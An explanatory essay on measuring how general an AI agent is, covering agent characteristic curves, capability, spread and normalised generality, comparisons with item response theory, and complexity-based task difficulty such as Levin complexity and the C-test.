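# Measuring how general an AI agent is: solving all tasks up to a given difficulty, within limited resources

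## What does it mean for an agent to be general?

In the study of intelligence, generality means coping with many kinds of task rather than a few. Psychologists have looked for it in people for more than a century. Early AI researchers also wanted it in their programs. They named one of the first well-known ones, from the late 1950s, the General Problem Solver, and the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) reflects the same ambition. For most of that time, the field had no way to measure how general a particular agent is. The usual psychological measures describe how test scores correlate across a group of people, and they give no figure for any one member. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure for individual agents. It defines an agent as general to the extent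 that it solves all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is.

An *agent* here is anything that attempts tasks, such as a person, a rat, a chess program, or a language model with its tools. A *task* is a kind of problem, such as multiplying numbers or finding the way through a maze, and an *item* is one instance of it, such as 17 × 23 or a particular maze. The agent gets a score on every item, from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Each item also has a *difficulty*, a number that ideally rises with the resources (memory, steps, time) needed to solve it. Researchers can derive difficulty from the item itself, such as from the size of a maze, or infer it from how many other agents fail the item.

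Testing produces a table with a row for each agent and a column for each item. A very small one, with two invented and exaggerated agents, might look like this:

| | Set an alarm (easy) | Look up a bus time (easy) | Draw a skyline from memory (hard) | Play back a sonata after one hearing (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple assistant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 0.5, and hardly anyone would call the two agents alike. A measure of generality has to capture the difference.

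### From all situations to all tasks of a given difficulty

The classical idea of general intelligence is success in every situation. In 1921 the psychologist Rudolf Pintner wrote of "the capacity of getting along well in all sorts of situations", which still describes what most people mean by the term.

No agent can literally have that capacity. Brains and computers have finite memory and run for a finite time, and for most kinds of problem somebody can write an item that needs more of both. For example, an agent can't multiply two numbers that have too many digits to fit in its memory. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining definitions. It finds that universal problem-solving is either an impossible criterion to meet or a trivial one, so it defines generality relative to a stated family of tasks and a stated resource budget, meaning the compute, time or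 memory that an agent may use.

There is also a mathematical objection. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem equally likely, because whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on the rest. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that this would make a general-purpose system impossible and the concept of general intelligence meaningless. The objection can be avoided by dropping the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that this assumption fails once problems are ranked by difficulty and very hard ones are allowed to be rare. Some agents can then be better than others across the full range of problems.

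They use a pocket calculator to illustrate what generality ought to mean. An ordinary calculator counts as general for multiplication, even though it fails on every number too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general. Both fail on infinitely many items, but the ordinary calculator fails only when the items exceed its capacity, whereas the even-numbers calculator would get 3 × 5 wrong for reasons unrelated to capacity.

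Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, where the resources that the tasks need determine the level. Somebody still has to decide which tasks belong in "all tasks", but the definition avoids the cruder method of counting the tasks an agent can do. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) shows that such a count depends on how one describes the tasks. The same system looks very general-purpose if one describes its use as "social media", and narrow if one describes it as "next-token prediction".

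### Generality is separate from capability

*Capability* is how difficult a task an agent can solve, and *generality* is how completely it covers the tasks below that difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that people conflate the two when they talk about general intelligence. They also observe that people are used to the idea of a savant, who is very capable within a specific set of tasks, but find it harder to picture a generic assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else.

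Under the new definition, that assistant is highly general but barely capable. The savant is a *specialist*, an agent that solves some hard tasks while failing easier ones of another kind. Ranking the assistant above the savant for generality sounds odd only if "general" is also taken to mean "clever". Hernández-Orallo uses an older description of the agents of interest here as "second-best" at everything, meaning reasonably good across the whole range but perhaps perfect at nothing.

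Two agents can also be equally general but differ greatly in capability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo imagine one agent that solves every item up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, and another that does the same up to difficulty 2. Both are perfectly general, but the first *dominates* the second because it solves everything the second solves and more. Two specialists may not be ordered this way, since each may solve items the other cannot.

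Generality helps anyone who relies on an agent, because it makes the agent's successes easier to predict. If a perfectly general agent has solved one item, it will solve any easier item, including items of a kind nobody has yet tried on it. But we can't infer from a savant's ability to draw a skyline that they can set an alarm clock.

### Two agents with the same average

Hernández-Orallo describes problems with measuring generality by variance, which is a measure of how far an agent's scores lie from their average. If generality means doing about equally well at everything, low variance would mean high generality, but then an agent that fails at every task would count as completely general because it has no variance. Variance also depends on the size of the scores. An agent scoring 6, 6, 4 and 6 on four tasks has a higher variance than one scoring 3, 3, 2 and 3, although its scores are the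 same ones doubled.

The 2021 paper gives an example of a worse problem with variance, in which it makes the wrong agent look more general. Two agents, A and B, attempt six tasks of four items each, and every answer is either right or wrong. Both average 0.625, or 15 items out of 24, but the variance of A's six task scores is 0.016 and that of B's is 0.203. These figures imply that A got two or three items right in every task, while B got 15 of the 16 items right in four tasks and none in the other two. A looks like the generalist because it gets some items right in every task.

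When the same items are sorted by difficulty, B is reliable on the easy ones and its success drops sharply as they get harder. A is about as unreliable on the easy items as on the hard ones. The 24 items fall into four domains, and A fails every item in one of them, including the easy ones. The task scores didn't show this because each task has at most two items from that domain, too few to make any single score stand out as low. If a general agent is one that solves everything up to some difficulty, only B is general.

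An *agent characteristic curve* plots an agent's average success against task difficulty. B's curve starts high and then falls, while A's is well short of full success even on the easy items. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compute both capability and generality from this curve, and their formula gives high generality to curves that stay high and then drop steeply.

Variance failed here for reasons that also apply to real test results. Using it means counting a score of 0.75 as the same achievement on every task, as if all the tasks were about equally hard. Variance also depends on how the tester groups the items into tasks. If we pool all 24 items, the difference between the agents disappears. Both have a variance of about 0.23, because the variance of right-or-wrong answers depends only on their average.

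This invented example depends heavily on the difficulty labels. If the tasks that B failed were really the easy ones, B would be the specialist, even though every score in the table would stay the same. Likewise, failing a whole domain counts against A only because some of the tasks in it are easy. Judging generality by difficulty therefore avoids arbitrary groupings of tasks, but it relies on the difficulty scale instead, and a bad scale will lead to wrong judgments.

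Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, apply the same argument to evaluating language models. Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An evaluator who knows only the average cannot tell them apart or predict how either will do when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes.

### Generalisation, and the ability to learn

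*Generalisation*, as distinct from generality, means success on cases unlike those in an agent's training. Narrow systems need it as much as broad ones. A program that learned to read chest X-rays at one hospital has generalised if it reads them correctly at another, even though it can do nothing else. Conversely, an agent that has rehearsed every simple office chore could score as highly general on a test of office chores without generalising much. Dhar and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, using "generality" for the performance an agent shows across environments.

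In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because testers often don't know what an agent has already seen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns about the word "new" for this reason. A task may be unfamiliar to the user and absent from the stated aims of training, yet closely resemble material in the vast body of text from which the model first learned. A table of results can't show whether this has happened, because it records only whether the agent succeeded. High measured generality is therefore good evidence about tasks like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about kinds of tasks the agent has never seen.

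An agent's generality can also depend on whether we count only what it can do now or include what it could learn to do. A pocket calculator can already do long division but can't learn anything, while an eight-year-old who hasn't been taught it may learn it within weeks, along with many other skills. Which is more general depends on whether we are asking about current ability or potential. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires skills, rather than the skills it already has. Comparing agents this way requires accounting for what each knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Some definitions of generality combine current ability and potential. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a definition in which a general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new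 skills.

The measure proposed by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues can be applied to either an agent's current skills or its potential to learn new ones. It requires only items, scores and difficulties, so a tester interested in potential can make learning the task and score agents on what they learn under controlled conditions. Their own experiments test skills agents already have, however they acquired them, so the results measure present competence and should not be read as forecasts of what an agent might become.

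### Why evaluators and regulators want the distinctions

An average score is of little help to evaluators judging what an agent can safely take on, or to regulators deciding which systems their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality", but it does not define that phrase, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation used in training instead, while acknowledging that this is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". They therefore exclude a model that can only play chess, however much computation went into it. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's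 research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring capability in several cognitive domains and deriving generality from the results. They reject plain averages over benchmarks partly because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Risk is the other reason to measure generality separately from capability. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) proposed describing AI hazards by generality, capability and control, each on its own scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future car that drives better than any human but poses a negligible risk of escaping human control because driving is all it does.

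## How is generality calculated from success at each difficulty?

Generality is calculated from the agent characteristic curve. The area under this curve is the agent's capability. *Spread* measures how far the curve departs from a clean drop, and generality is one divided by spread. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, worked out most of the formulas and proved their main properties three years before Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published the version described here.

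### Capability is the area under the curve

To draw the curve, a tester averages the agent's scores on all the items at each difficulty h. This average, written ψ(h), is the height of the curve at h. For example, if the agent gets eight out of ten items right at difficulty 3, then ψ(3) = 0.8. If few items share exactly the same difficulty, the tester can group items of similar difficulty, average the scores within each group, and join the averages with straight lines.

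Capability, Ψ, is the area under the result:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, from h = 0 upwards

Success is a proportion and has no units, so the area under the curve is in units of difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a rectangular curve, 1 high and 5 wide, so its capability is 5.

An average score is simpler, but it depends on how many items of each difficulty the test contains. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that if a task has infinitely many items and the agent can solve only finitely many, the agent's success rate is zero however good it is. Adding impossible items lowers the average but adds no area under the curve. In their example, a simple learning program has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Average score and capability are proportional only if the test has the same number of items at each difficulty and the difficulties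 are evenly spaced.

Another candidate is the difficulty at which the curve drops most steeply. That works for smooth S-shaped curves, but real ones are often jagged. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plotted one program's results on 25 letter-series puzzles, the curve was too jagged for them to sensibly compare its slope with that of a person's curve. The area under the curve can be calculated for any shape, and on a symmetrical S-shaped curve it equals the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time.

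The area must be finite, which is a problem for multiple-choice tests. An agent that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the items right at every difficulty, so its area grows as long as the tester adds harder items. Hernández-Orallo suggests either fixing a maximum difficulty or counting an item as solved only if the agent's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70%.

### Spread measures the departure from a clean drop

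Capability alone can't distinguish an agent that solves the easy half of a test from one that solves the hard half. The next quantity, M, does this by weighting each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

This quantity, M, is the first moment of the curve. Dividing it by capability gives M/Ψ, the average difficulty of the agent's successes, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call *expected difficulty*. If an agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, its successes are spread evenly between 0 and 5, so their average difficulty is 2.5. For any perfect step like this one, expected difficulty is half of capability. Twice the expected difficulty minus the capability is therefore zero for a perfect step and positive for every other curve.

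That difference could serve as the measure, except that it shrinks as capability grows. Take an agent with full success up to difficulty 4 and half success from 4 to 6. Its capability is 5 and the difference is 0.2. Now move the same blurred drop up the scale, so that the agent has full success to 9 and half success from 9 to 11. The difference falls to 0.1, although the drop is exactly as blurred as before. Multiplying by capability corrects this, since 0.2 × 5 and 0.1 × 10 both equal 1. A square root then returns the result to units of difficulty:

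S = √((2M/Ψ − Ψ) · Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

This is the spread, and generality is 1/S.

Rearranging the formula shows which results count against an agent. Each failure below the agent's capability is weighted by how far below it lies, and each success above the capability by how far above. S² is twice the sum of these weighted results, so failing a trivial item adds much more to S² than failing one just below the agent's capability.

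### Four agents with the same capability

The table shows the calculation for four agents on difficulties from 0 to 10. All four agents have a capability of 5, and they also have the same average score if the items are spread evenly across this range. The last column is a rescaled version of generality, explained below.

| Agent | Success at each difficulty | M | M/Ψ | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
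|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Full to 5, then none | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Blurred step | Full to 4, half from 4 to 6, then none | 13 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Flat | Half at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reversed | None to 5, then full to 10 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the blurred step, M = 8 + 5 = 13, where 8 comes from the region of full success and 5 from the region of half success. Then 2 × 13 − 5² = 1.

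When a curve never rises, its spread can be understood as variation in the agent's limits across kinds of task. Suppose that in each kind, the agent always succeeds up to some limit of difficulty and always fails beyond it. Capability is then the average of these limits, and spread is their standard deviation, the usual measure of variation. The blurred step could belong to an agent with a limit of 4 in half of its tasks and 6 in the other half. The flat curve could belong to one that fails at every difficulty in half of its tasks and succeeds at every difficulty in the rest. Hernández-Orallo proves a special case of this relationship, in which success falls off along a bell curve and the spread is the bell curve's standard deviation.

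An agent that solves music tasks up to difficulty 2 and arithmetic tasks up to difficulty 8, with both equally represented in the test, has a capability of 5 and a spread of 3. Its success curve drops vertically at 2 and again at 8, so a measure based on the steepest slope would rate it as perfectly general. Correlating success with difficulty would not work either. The correlation is only about −0.87 for an agent that solves every task up to one difficulty and none beyond it, as Hernández-Orallo notes, but it reaches −1 for an agent whose average success at each difficulty falls in a straight line from full to none.

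An agent can also have low generality because it is unreliable. The same flat curve could come from an agent that gets every item right half the time, at random. Giving it the same item several times would reveal this. The 70% threshold in the 2018 version was meant to distinguish this agent from a specialised one, because the random agent would not count as solving any item. The 2021 version averages the scores directly, so both agents get a spread of 5. Psychologists already had a measure of a person's reliability that, for a bell-shaped fall-off, has the same formula, one divided by the standard deviation.

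Real tests add to the measured spread. If the step agent guesses among four options on everything above difficulty 5, its capability rises to 6.25 and its spread rises from 0 to about 2.2. Joining the averages with straight lines adds less spread, because it stretches a drop from full success to none over at least the gap between two neighbouring difficulties. In Hernández-Orallo's plots, two "maximally general" agents have a generality of 17.32 rather than infinity, which is what a gap of 0.2 produces. Very high generality values can therefore reflect how finely the tester spaced the items.

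An agent that fails every item also has a spread of zero, a flaw this measure shares with variance. The result is consistent with the definition, since the agent does solve everything up to difficulty 0, but it is a good reason to always report capability alongside generality.

### Normalised generality

Generality in its raw form depends on the units of difficulty. If a tester switches from hours to minutes, every spread becomes 60 times larger and every generality 60 times smaller. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale the measure using three reference cases, where q is the highest difficulty in the test:

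- a perfect step has S² = 0
- a flat curve has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ)
- a reversed step, with success on only the hardest items, has S² = 2Ψ(q − Ψ)

Normalised generality should be 1, 0 and −1 in these cases. The simplest formula that gives those values is

normalised generality = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

The formula printed in the 2021 paper is slightly different. It subtracts the flat curve's S² from the agent's, divides by the gap between the flat and reversed cases, takes the square root and changes the sign. For the step agent in the table, (0 − 25)/25 is −1, which has no real square root. No agent could score above zero either, because a real square root is never negative and the sign is then changed. This contradicts the paper's stated range of −1 to +1.

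The formula above leaves out the root. A signed root, which keeps the sign of the number under it, would also fit the three reference cases but give different values between them. The agent with limits of 2 and 8 would get 0.64 without the root and 0.8 with a signed root. Anyone comparing their own results with published ones needs to know which version produced the published results, and can check the R code for the measure that Hernández-Orallo has put online.

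An agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty scores about 0, so a positive value suggests that an agent does better on easier items. But the value also depends on the test's maximum difficulty. If the tester extends the range to 20 and the flat agent fails everything above 10, its spread is still 5, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.67. The higher value is correct in the sense that the agent's successes now all lie in the easier half of the test, but the agent itself hasn't changed. Two normalised values are therefore comparable only if both tests run from trivial items to ones that are out of reach. The value is undefined for an agent that solves everything in the range or nothing in it, because the formula then divides by zero.

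### Why a general agent is predictable

Capability can increase without loss of generality. Suppose an agent's curve moves k units to the right, with full success filling the gap on the left. Ψ increases by k, while 2M and Ψ² both increase by 2kΨ + k², so the spread stays the same. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, such a shift raises capability from 10.50 to 14.51 and leaves the spread at 0.25.

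This no longer holds if the agent fails some of the easier items. If the step agent learns to solve items between 8 and 10 but not those between 5 and 8, its capability rises from 5 to 7 and its spread from 0 to about 3.5. If it learned the items between 5 and 7 instead, it would gain as much capability and remain perfectly general. For a given capability, moving successes towards easier items always increases generality, a property that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call *compactness*. If difficulty represents the resources that a task needs, a perfectly general agent has reached its capability with the fewest resources.

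As mentioned earlier, a perfectly general agent that solves one item also solves every easier one, a property called *task transitivity*. The more capable of two such agents also solves everything the other does, which is called *agent transitivity*, so someone replacing one perfectly general system with a more capable one could be sure of losing nothing.

Real agents aren't perfectly general, so a higher curve doesn't guarantee that a new system solves every item the old one solves. Suppose that at difficulty 7 the new system solves 60% of the items and the old one 40%. The old system's 40% may be exactly the items that the new one fails. Hernández-Orallo notes that the guarantee holds only if the new system solves all items at every difficulty where the old one solves any.

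A low spread still limits how badly an agent can do on easy items. Because S² weights each failure by its distance below capability, the area lost to failures at least d units below capability is at most S²/(2d). An agent with a capability of 5 and a spread of 1 can therefore fail at most about 8% of the items up to difficulty 2, averaged over that range. For an agent with a spread of 5, the formula sets no limit on these failures, and the flat agent fails half of the items.

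A generality score applies only to the kinds of task in the test. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the approach rewards success on as many easy items as possible but doesn't measure how different those items are. For example, a pocket calculator tested only on multiplication could produce a perfect step.

The mix of tasks within each difficulty also affects the curve. Suppose an agent can do all the arithmetic at difficulty 3 and none of the music. Its curve there has a height of 0.9 if nine items in ten are arithmetic and the rest are music, but 0.5 if they are split evenly. Calculating the area under the curve removes the effect of having too many easy or hard items, but not the effect of having too many tasks of one kind at the same difficulty.

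### Comparison with item response theory

Psychologists have their own well-established way of relating success to difficulty. *Item response theory* takes a table of right and wrong answers from many test-takers and estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for an item with a discrimination of 3. The fitting software looks for the values that best explain the observed answers.

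This method has become popular for evaluating language models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses it because a plain accuracy score treats all items alike. Once an evaluator has estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can use a new model's answers to place it on the same ability scale. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fits the formula to 1,000 openly available models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

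The approach has no equivalent of spread. In the usual models, steepness is a property of the items, and test-takers differ only in ability. Every agent therefore has the same shape of curve, moved left or right, and an agent that does better on hard items than on easy ones fits the model badly. Psychologists look for such test-takers with *person-fit* statistics, which can detect a weak student who copied some hard answers from a neighbour, or a strong one who misread easy questions in a second language.

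Some person-fit statistics come close to measuring generality, because they compare a person's answers with an ideal pattern in which the easiest items are all right and the rest are all wrong. But they use only the rank order of the items and count each item equally, so their results depend on how many items the test has at each difficulty. Other person-fit statistics treat this ideal pattern, which has infinite generality, as an anomaly, because their underlying model predicts that answers become gradually less reliable near a person's limit.

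Item response theory is also population-based, so one agent's result depends on which others took the test. This is manageable for people, because testers can recruit large samples from an existing population. The 1,000 MMLU models came from a public leaderboard, and many were near-copies. Only 869 were distinct, and they covered just 50 combinations of model family and size. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

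The scale has no natural zero either. The MMLU analysis assumes that abilities and difficulties both centre on zero, so an item with a difficulty of 0 is middling, not trivial, and easier items have negative difficulties. Capability is an area measured from zero upwards, so a tester using these difficulties must first decide where to put zero.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the joint estimation by requiring a difficulty for each item before drawing any agent's curve. If that difficulty comes from the item itself, an agent's capability and generality don't depend on who else took the test. But somebody has to find a good difficulty scale for every kind of task, which item response theory does automatically.

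### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose evaluating language models for generality and dropping the idea of intelligence. They argue that tests of "intelligence" assume that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability, and that success comes from a real underlying property. They think only the first assumption is needed. As evidence against the other two, they show that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer in LMArena, a ranking based on human judgements.

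Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains it only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that serves all three sports. The third trains for all three and succeeds. Since Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, the story illustrates their position but does little to support it.

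The earlier argument about averages is better, and it is a good reason to measure generality. The same average can result from different patterns of failure, so an evaluation has to look at the shape of the curve. It is less clear that measuring generality frees evaluators from choosing a set of tasks, because somebody still has to decide which items to test at each difficulty, and the curve changes with that choice.

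The paper's mathematics has a more serious problem. It first defines generality as average performance across tasks, which is the kind of score it goes on to reject. It then switches to one divided by spread, citing Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but with a different formula for spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ = M/Ψ

This formula measures how widely the agent's successes scatter around their average difficulty. For a perfect step at difficulty c, it gives c³/12, whereas the original formula gives 0. A perfect generalist with a capability of 5 therefore gets a spread of about 3.2 and a generality of 0.31, while one with a capability of 10 gets a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. The second agent is rated much less general only because it is more capable.

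The new formula also doesn't account for whether the successes are on easy or hard items. The reversed agent, which fails everything up to 5 and solves everything from 5 to 10, has the same spread as the step agent. An agent that can solve only items between 9 and 10 gets a generality of about 3.5, far above the other agents, but the original measure gives it a normalised generality of −1, the lowest possible.

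The change looks like a mistake, since Dhar and colleagues say they are following the 2021 definition and describe low spread as success on the easier items followed by a clean decline. Their argument for looking at the whole curve doesn't depend on the change, but anyone calculating the spread should use √(2M − Ψ²).

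## Which tasks count, and what makes one harder than another?

A tester can calculate capability and spread for any set of items and difficulties, even a poorly chosen one, and theory gives little help in choosing well. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) contrasts AI with aeronautics, where engineers understand how changing the wind speed in a simulation affects the task of flying. AI researchers mostly pick tasks case by case and can't say how a board game compares with answering questions.

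### Where difficulty comes from

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to count something in the item, such as the squares in a maze or the objects an animal has to remember, but the tester has to know which property makes items hard. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, illustrates the problem with division. Longer numbers seem to make 1252/626 harder than 6/3, but 13528/13528 is longer still and the answer is obviously 1. A rule that repeated numbers make an item easy would fix this case but fail for powers, since 13528 to the power of 13528 is no easier than any other power of that size.

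Thórisson and colleagues instead suggest a physical measure, based on what fraction of the action sequences an agent could take within a given time and energy would complete the task. This fraction is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. For tasks done one after another, the fractions multiply. But listing every sequence is practical only for very small tasks.

Testers can also base difficulty on human performance, using the proportion of people who fail an item or the time a skilled person needs for it, as the AI evaluation organisation METR does. The results are easy to interpret, but they reflect what people happen to be good at. For example, choosing the panel with fewer dots is trivial for an adult who is allowed to count, but researchers have used it to test dolphins, bears and salamanders (Hernández-Orallo, 2015, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*). Failure rates also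 don't distinguish between items beyond human ability, because every item that nobody solves gets the same difficulty.

Measuring a task's difficulty by how often a group of AI systems fails it doesn't rely on people, but the result depends on which systems are in the group. One way to avoid choosing a group is to include every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, considered this and found that the few shortest programs would then almost entirely determine the measured difficulty.

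In a competition, an opponent's strength can serve as the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo tried this on the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, treating each of the 12 programs as an item whose difficulty was its final score. The winner, Zappa, beat every program except the one that came last, which held it to a draw. Because Zappa failed to beat the easiest opponent, its generality was only 0.28, the third lowest in the field. The measure should behave this way, but the difficulty scale applies only to that tournament, since leaving out one program would change the others' scores. Average generality was higher in 2015 (0.87, against 0.52 in 2005), but the two tournaments have different scales, so this doesn't show that chess programs had become more general.

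### The cheapest solution

Another approach defines difficulty by the solution, so a task is hard if only a long or slow program can solve it. This ties difficulty to resources more directly than the other approaches do.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, use the example 1010101010101010. A program can print this by repeating "10" eight times, and a program that prints a million digits of the same pattern would hardly be longer. A million digits from coin tosses would almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves.

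No computer can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. Confirming that no shorter program prints the string would require running all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. The measure also ignores time, so a short program counts as simple even if it takes a century to run.

*Levin complexity*, written Kt, deals with both problems by adding a charge for time:

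Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p in bits + log₂(steps p takes)], over all programs p that print x

Suppose a 10-bit program prints a string in 1,024 steps. Its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps is 10 + 10 = 20. A 14-bit program that prints the same string in 16 steps has a lower total, 14 + 4 = 18. A computer can find the lowest total because any program that runs for long enough eventually exceeds the best total found so far.

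Kt is roughly the logarithm of the effort needed to find a solution by brute force. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so trying them all for S steps each takes about 2^L × S steps. The base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ S, so each extra bit of Kt doubles the effort.

A task and its solution are the same thing when the task is to produce a string, but not when it is to solve a maze or play a game. Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out in *C-tests revisited* that a very complex environment can have a very simple solution. For example, a maze may have thousands of passages and still be solved by walking straight ahead. The difficulty of a task should therefore be the fewest resources that an acceptable solution requires, where a solution is acceptable if its expected score reaches some threshold.

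The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without it, a program that does the task badly can set the task's difficulty. One alternative in the 2014 note is to divide each program's length by its score and take the lowest result as the difficulty. In the note's example, a one-bit program scores 0.42, which gives 2.38 bits per unit of score, and the best two-bit program scores 0.78, which gives 2.56. Every longer program has at least 3 bits per unit, even with a perfect score, so the one-bit program sets the difficulty.

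If difficulty is program length alone, every agent's curve must eventually reach zero. An agent that is an 80-bit program can't solve a task of difficulty 81, because it would then be an 80-bit solution to that task. The area under the curve is therefore finite, as the definition of capability requires. With Kt, the area may be infinite unless the test limits the number of steps, since a short program may solve very hard tasks by running for a very long time.

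Measuring the difficulty of a single item needs one more adjustment, because the program that solves 1252/626 with the fewest resources simply prints 2. In *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo solves this by considering the whole task. For division, this means listing the program that gets 10% of all divisions right with the fewest resources, the one that gets 20% right with the fewest, and so on. An item's difficulty is the amount of resources used by the least demanding program on the list that solves it. A program that only prints 2 gets onto the list only if many divisions have that answer.

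### The C-test

Letter series are simple enough for a computer to calculate their Kt. In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo used them to build the C-test, in which people continue a series of letters and Kt gives the difficulty of each series. At difficulty 9, for example, a, d, g, j continues with m. At difficulty 12, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two series alternate, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time.

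A computer generated the letter series. Each series had to have a pattern that explained every letter, and no other explanation of similar complexity, because a person who found a different rule that fit just as well might lose the mark. People did worse on series with higher Kt, so a difficulty calculated without any human data predicted what people found hard, at least for letter series. Their scores also correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

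In the 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo gives the average human curve a capability of 9.86 and a generality of 0.39. The data cover only difficulties 7 to 14, and the calculation assumes that people solve everything below 7 and nothing above 14. The first assumption accounts for 7 of the 9.86 units of capability. It also affects generality, because failures on the easiest items lower it most. If people missed 5% of the items below 7 through carelessness, capability would fall only to 9.51, but generality would fall to about 0.30.

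The curve is also an average over people. Even if each person were perfectly general, differences between their limits would make the curve less steep. A typical person's generality on this test was therefore probably higher than 0.39.

More recently, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tested AI models on sequences of increasing complexity, again without using human scores as a reference. It estimates complexity by running a very large number of small programs and counting how often each string comes out, on the principle that strings with short programs turn up more often. The forecasting models it tested became less accurate as the sequences became more complex.

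### Changing the scale

Kt is the logarithm of search effort, so a tester could equally well measure difficulty by the effort itself. The items would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would change. The table compares three invented agents on the two scales. A difficulty of h bits becomes 2^h − 1 steps, so that both scales start at zero. Two of the agents have different limits in two equally common kinds of task.

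| Agent | Capability in bits | Spread in bits | Capability in steps | Spread in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Limits of 2 and 8 bits | 5 | 3 | 129 | 126 |
| Limits of 7 and 9 bits | 8 | 1 | 319 | 192 |

The first agent's results still form a perfect step, as they would under any change of scale that preserves the order of the items, but most of the other comparisons change. In bits, the first agent is more capable than the second, but in steps it has less than half the second agent's capability. The third agent is more general than the second in bits but less general in steps.

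Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the area changes with the scale, and prefers scales whose units can sensibly be added together. This rules out scales such as a simple ranking of items from easiest to hardest, but it doesn't settle the choice between bits and steps, since both can be added. Anyone claiming that one imperfect agent is more general than another therefore needs to justify the spacing of the scale as well as its order.

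### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A pattern that takes one instruction in one language may take a page in another, so a definition of complexity has to name a *reference machine*, the computer whose language counts. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a translator. Switching from machine U to machine V therefore changes the Kolmogorov complexity of a string by no more than a constant:

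|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the string. For Kt, the time that the translation takes counts as well.

A constant of 200 bits would hardly matter for tasks whose solutions take a million bits. But the human data on the C-test cover only 7 units of difficulty, so with a constant of 200 bits, those items could be in any order of difficulty on another machine. Hernández-Orallo accepts that this problem is worst for agents of low capability.

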